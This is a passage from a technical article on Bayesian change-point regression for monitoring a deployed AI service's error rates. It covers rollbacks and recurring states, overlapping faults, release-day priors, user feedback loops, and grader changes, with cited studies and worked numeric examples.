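Because the model starts afresh after each change point, it has to relearn the system's earlier behaviour when an operator undoes a faulty release.

Suppose 400 long prompts produce 20 errors, and another 400 produce 60 after a bad release. The operator rolls back the release, and the next 100 long prompts produce 5 errors. The Bayes factor for a change at the rollback depends on the prior for the new segment.

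| Treatment of the new segment | Prior for its error rate | Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh | Every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable | 4.6 |
| Linked to the faulty segment | Centred on 15%, with the weight of 20 requests | 16 |
| Returns to the original state | Based on the original 20 errors in 400 | 75 |

The link helps even though it points towards the wrong rate, because it rules out implausible rates such as 60%. Allowing a return to the original state helps far more. The operator doesn't know whether a change is a return or a fresh start, so the model should allow for both. If it gives them equal prior probability, the Bayes factor is about 40.

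Models with recurring states keep a list of states, each with its own parameters, and estimate which state the system was in at each moment. Every return to a state adds to the data about it. *Multipartition model for multiple change point identification* (Pedroso, Loschi and Quintana, 2021) cites an analysis of US real interest rates by Garcia and Perron that used this approach. Garcia and Perron found three average rates but only two levels of variance, with the second and third periods sharing one level. Some hidden-state models only let the state move forward, so an operator should check that the software allows returns to earlier states.

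Linking neighbouring segments makes more sense when a small update leaves most behaviour nearly unchanged. The sparse prior on differences described earlier is one such link. Under that prior, however, the recovery after a rollback is a second set of changes that happens to cancel the first.

Allowing dependence between neighbouring segments or letting states recur makes the computation harder. Solari's exact method scores each possible segment separately, which works because the segments' parameters are independent. Solari notes that such methods can sometimes handle dependence between neighbours by tracking more information at each step. Recurring states are more difficult because a segment's score then depends on every earlier segment in the same state. A Gibbs sampler can handle them by drawing each state's coefficients using all the segments currently assigned to it.

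If the log records the release, a simpler repair is to add the release as a feature with one coefficient for the whole log, so that after the rollback the model can again use data from before the fault. But this can't help with an unlabelled change, such as a routing error.

A model that doesn't account for returns to an earlier state can still detect the changes. In three of the four simulation designs in *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints*, a network changes and later returns to its original state. The method has no recurring states, yet its average adjusted Rand index in these designs was between 0.92 and 0.97. However, each segment contained at least 75 networks. A request log may contain only a few hours of data after a rollback, and then the evidence from the original state matters much more.

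### Faults that start and stop at different times

Every coefficient gets a new value at each change point and keeps it until the next. Real faults overlap, as the three Claude Code faults of 2026 did. They started and ended on six different dates, which would divide the data into seven segments. With 20 features, the model would need 140 coefficients, although 20 original values and six changes might be enough to describe what happened.

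Pedroso and colleagues' multipartition model gives each parameter its own change points. If ρⱼ is the set of segments for parameter *j*, the prior is

P(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) = P(ρ₁) × P(ρ₂) × … × P(ρ_d)

In a request log, the effect of length could change on 4 March and the effect of the client on 26 March, while the effect of language stayed constant. The model could then estimate the effect of language from the whole log.

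Pedroso and colleagues tested the idea on the mean and variance of normal data, with 400 simulated series per design. In one design, the mean changed four times and the variance changed once, at a different date. Their model found the right number of changes for both parameters in over 85% of series. A model with one shared set of dates found one change too few in 75% of series, and its most common estimates left out the change in variance.

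In the same tests, a third model, which assumed constant noise and allowed only the mean to change, detected too many changes in almost every series of that design. Datta and colleagues' model also has a single noise variance, so an update that makes scores more erratic could lead it to detect changes in features' effects that never happened.

Pedroso and colleagues also analysed 103 quarters of US real interest rates. The most probable change dates were after the third quarters of 1972 and 1980 for the mean, and after the third quarter of 1973 for the variance. When the mean and variance shared one set of change dates, the most probable set contained only the two changes in the mean. On 2,000 measurements from human chromosome 1, drawing 50,000 samples took five hours. Pedroso and colleagues did not test the model on regressions with features.

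They also acknowledge that independence between the sets of dates may be unrealistic. If one release changes three coefficients, the matching dates are coincidences under the model. With 4,000 possible positions, each extra match lowers the prior probability by a factor of roughly 4,000.

van den Boom, De Iorio and colleagues (2023), in *The Multivariate Bernoulli detector*, use shared dates but allow some series to stay the same at each one. The model draws the number of change points, then their positions, then which series change at each position. At least one series must change. With three series there are seven possible combinations, and the default prior makes them equally probable. With 20 coefficients the same default would expect about ten of them to change each time, so a monitor would need a prior that favours small sets.

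The model was tested in simulations and on 25,159 intensive care stays, where the three series were the daily chances of discharge home, transfer to another facility and death. The chance of discharge home was low on the first day and high for the rest of the first two weeks, while the chance of death varied little with the length of stay. The model selected from 36 predictors separately for each outcome, but held their effects constant over time. It can therefore serve as a guide to linking change times across series, but not to finding a change in the effect of an input such as prompt length.

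The sampler of van den Boom and colleagues is also relevant to yes-or-no outcomes. Like the Pólya-Gamma method, it adds artificial unknowns, but these are so strongly correlated with the change points that updates using them rarely move the change points far. The sampler therefore alternates between these small moves and larger ones that use only the original data.

*A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints*, published in November 2026, also uses shared dates. Its classifier distinguishes segments by both individual links in a network and totals such as the number of links. A change is local if only a few individual links distinguish the two segments, and global if the totals do. On a request log, a fault on long prompts would be local and a fault on all requests would be global.

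Tests of the method used four types of simulated network, with 50 series of each. When the change was purely local, a version that used only the totals scored 0.04 on the adjusted Rand index, compared with 0.92 for the full method. When the change was purely global, a version that used only individual links scored 0.03, compared with 0.97 for the full method. A monitor should likewise include both an overall error rate and separate effects for each feature.

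The paper also applied the method to 100 weeks of emails at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and to 184 weeks of conflicts between countries. It found four changes at Enron. One involved staff connected to electricity trading and came just before federal regulators imposed price controls in California. Another, during the congressional hearings of 2002, was a general drop in communication with no clear change in individual links. These explanations are plausible, but the true change dates are unknown, and competing methods found between one and twelve changes in the conflict data.

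Change dates shared across features can represent staggered faults if only a few effects change at each date. Shared dates are better than separate ones when one release affects several features, but not when the changes are unrelated.

### Changes that follow releases or each other

The uniform prior on dates assumes that the date of one change is unrelated to the date of the next. In practice, a bad release often leads to a quick fix, which puts two changes close together. Some priors fit this pattern even less well, such as the network method's, which favours evenly spaced changes. In a 30-day log, it makes segments of 10, 10 and 10 days almost 500 times as probable as segments of 14, 2 and 14. It is therefore a poor choice for an operator looking for short faults.

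The prior can also favour release days. Solari's prior allows this because it is a product of one factor per segment, and each factor can depend on the segment's length and the date of its boundary. Suppose a 30-day log has five release days, and the operator considers a change ten times as likely on each of them as on any other day. If there is one change, each release day has a prior probability of 13%, compared with 3% under a uniform prior. Other days should keep some probability, because routing and hardware can change without a release.

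### Users who react to the system

The model takes the features as given, but users respond to bad answers by rephrasing the request, giving up, or taking difficult work to another service.

This does not always bias the results. The probability of the whole log is a product of two kinds of terms:

∏ᵢ p(*x*ᵢ | earlier requests and outcomes) × p(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, β)

The coefficients β appear only in the second kind. If users respond to errors by writing shorter prompts, the mix of requests changes, but the model can still estimate the error rate for each length. This fails when users' reaction depends on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the log, such as task difficulty.

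Suppose the system gets worse at hard tasks and half of them go elsewhere:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 160 errors in 8,000 (2%) | 160 errors in 8,000 (2%) |
| Hard tasks | 400 errors in 2,000 (20%) | 300 errors in 1,000 (30%) |
| All tasks | 560 errors in 10,000 (5.6%) | 460 errors in 9,000 (5.1%) |

The system has become worse, but the overall error rate has fallen. A model without a column for difficulty could report an improvement.

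Rephrasing can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks fail at first, half of those users try again, and half of the second attempts fail. The log then contains 125 errors in 1,050 requests, or 11.9%. If all 100 users try again after a "try again" button is added, the log contains 150 errors in 1,100 requests, or 13.6%, although the system is no worse. The operator can avoid this by counting only the first attempt at each task, or by marking repeated attempts with a feature.

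*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a high predicted risk by arranging a follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents the patient's return, a correct warning looks like a mistake. The paper also lists other possible sources of bias, including clinicians who consult the algorithm only for difficult cases and patients who leave a hospital because of how it performs.

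One fix is to weight each observation by 1 divided by its probability of appearing in the data. In the example, hard tasks are now half as likely to reach the system, so each counts twice. The weighted error rate is (160 + 2 × 300)/10,000, or 7.6%, the rate the original mix of tasks would have produced. This requires the operator to know which tasks are hard and how many users have left. Weighting would not work if all the hard tasks had gone elsewhere, because the data would contain none to weight.

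Feng and colleagues considered randomly assigning patients to follow-up or usual care with chosen, and therefore known, probabilities. They compared this with using ordinary, non-randomised data in simulations where the algorithm became less accurate after 500 patients. A monitor that ignored clinicians' reactions was sometimes the fastest to detect the change and sometimes one of the slowest. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those with usual care, because fewer patients received usual care under randomisation.

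The most powerful monitors in these simulations compared each patient's outcome with the risk predicted from the patient's features and treatment. They performed about equally well with and without randomisation. The change-point regression makes a similar comparison. Without randomisation, each method must assume that the recorded features account for everything that affects both the reaction and the outcome, and the data can't confirm this.

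An AI provider can't randomly decide which users stay, but it can send a random share of requests to an older version. Both versions then receive the same mix of tasks, so a difference in error rates must come from the versions. If the provider randomises each request separately, users' earlier experiences are balanced too. This comparison would miss a server fault that affects both versions equally.

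Fixed test requests can detect such a fault because users' reactions cannot change them. The operator could randomly sample opening requests from an old log and resend them every day. Later turns are less suitable because they respond to the old system's answers. The sample will gradually become less typical of current use, so the operator should add new requests in a separate set and keep the old ones for comparison.

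Missing grades cause a similar bias. Suppose 10% of answers are bad, and users rate 5% of bad answers and 1% of good ones. About 36% of the ratings are then for bad answers. If frustration leads users to rate only 3% of bad answers, that share falls to 25%, which looks like an improvement. Grading a random sample avoids the problem. The operator can grade a larger share of rare kinds of request, as long as the analysis accounts for the different sampling rates.

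### Graders that change

A change in the grader can look like a change in the deployed system. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong both before and after the grader changes. The old grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, so the measured error rate is 4.95%. The new grader catches 90% but wrongly flags 3%, so the measured rate rises to 7.35%. With 10,000 graded requests a day, the difference between one day before the change and one day after would be about seven standard errors.

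*A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints* gives a real example of a change in measurement. An early analysis of the Enron data treated each email account as a separate person, and one of its change points turned out to be an employee switching from one address to another. The 100 accounts belonged to 89 people, so the final analysis combined each person's accounts.

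The grader version recorded in each row shows when the grader changed but not how much the change affected the results. To measure the effect, the operator can store old answers and regrade them with the new version. In this example, the old grader would flag about 99 of 2,000 stored answers and the new one about 147. The answers are identical, so the difference must come from the grader. This works even if the grader and the system change on the same day.

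To correct the error rate itself, the operator also needs some answers that people have checked. If a grader catches a share *s* of wrong answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, then

true error rate = (reported error rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Both graders then give the correct figure of 5%. The values of *s* and *f* may differ between kinds of request. If the new grader wrongly flags long answers more often than short ones, the model could show a change in the effect of length that a single correction for all requests would not remove. The checked sample therefore needs enough examples of each kind of request the operator wants to compare.
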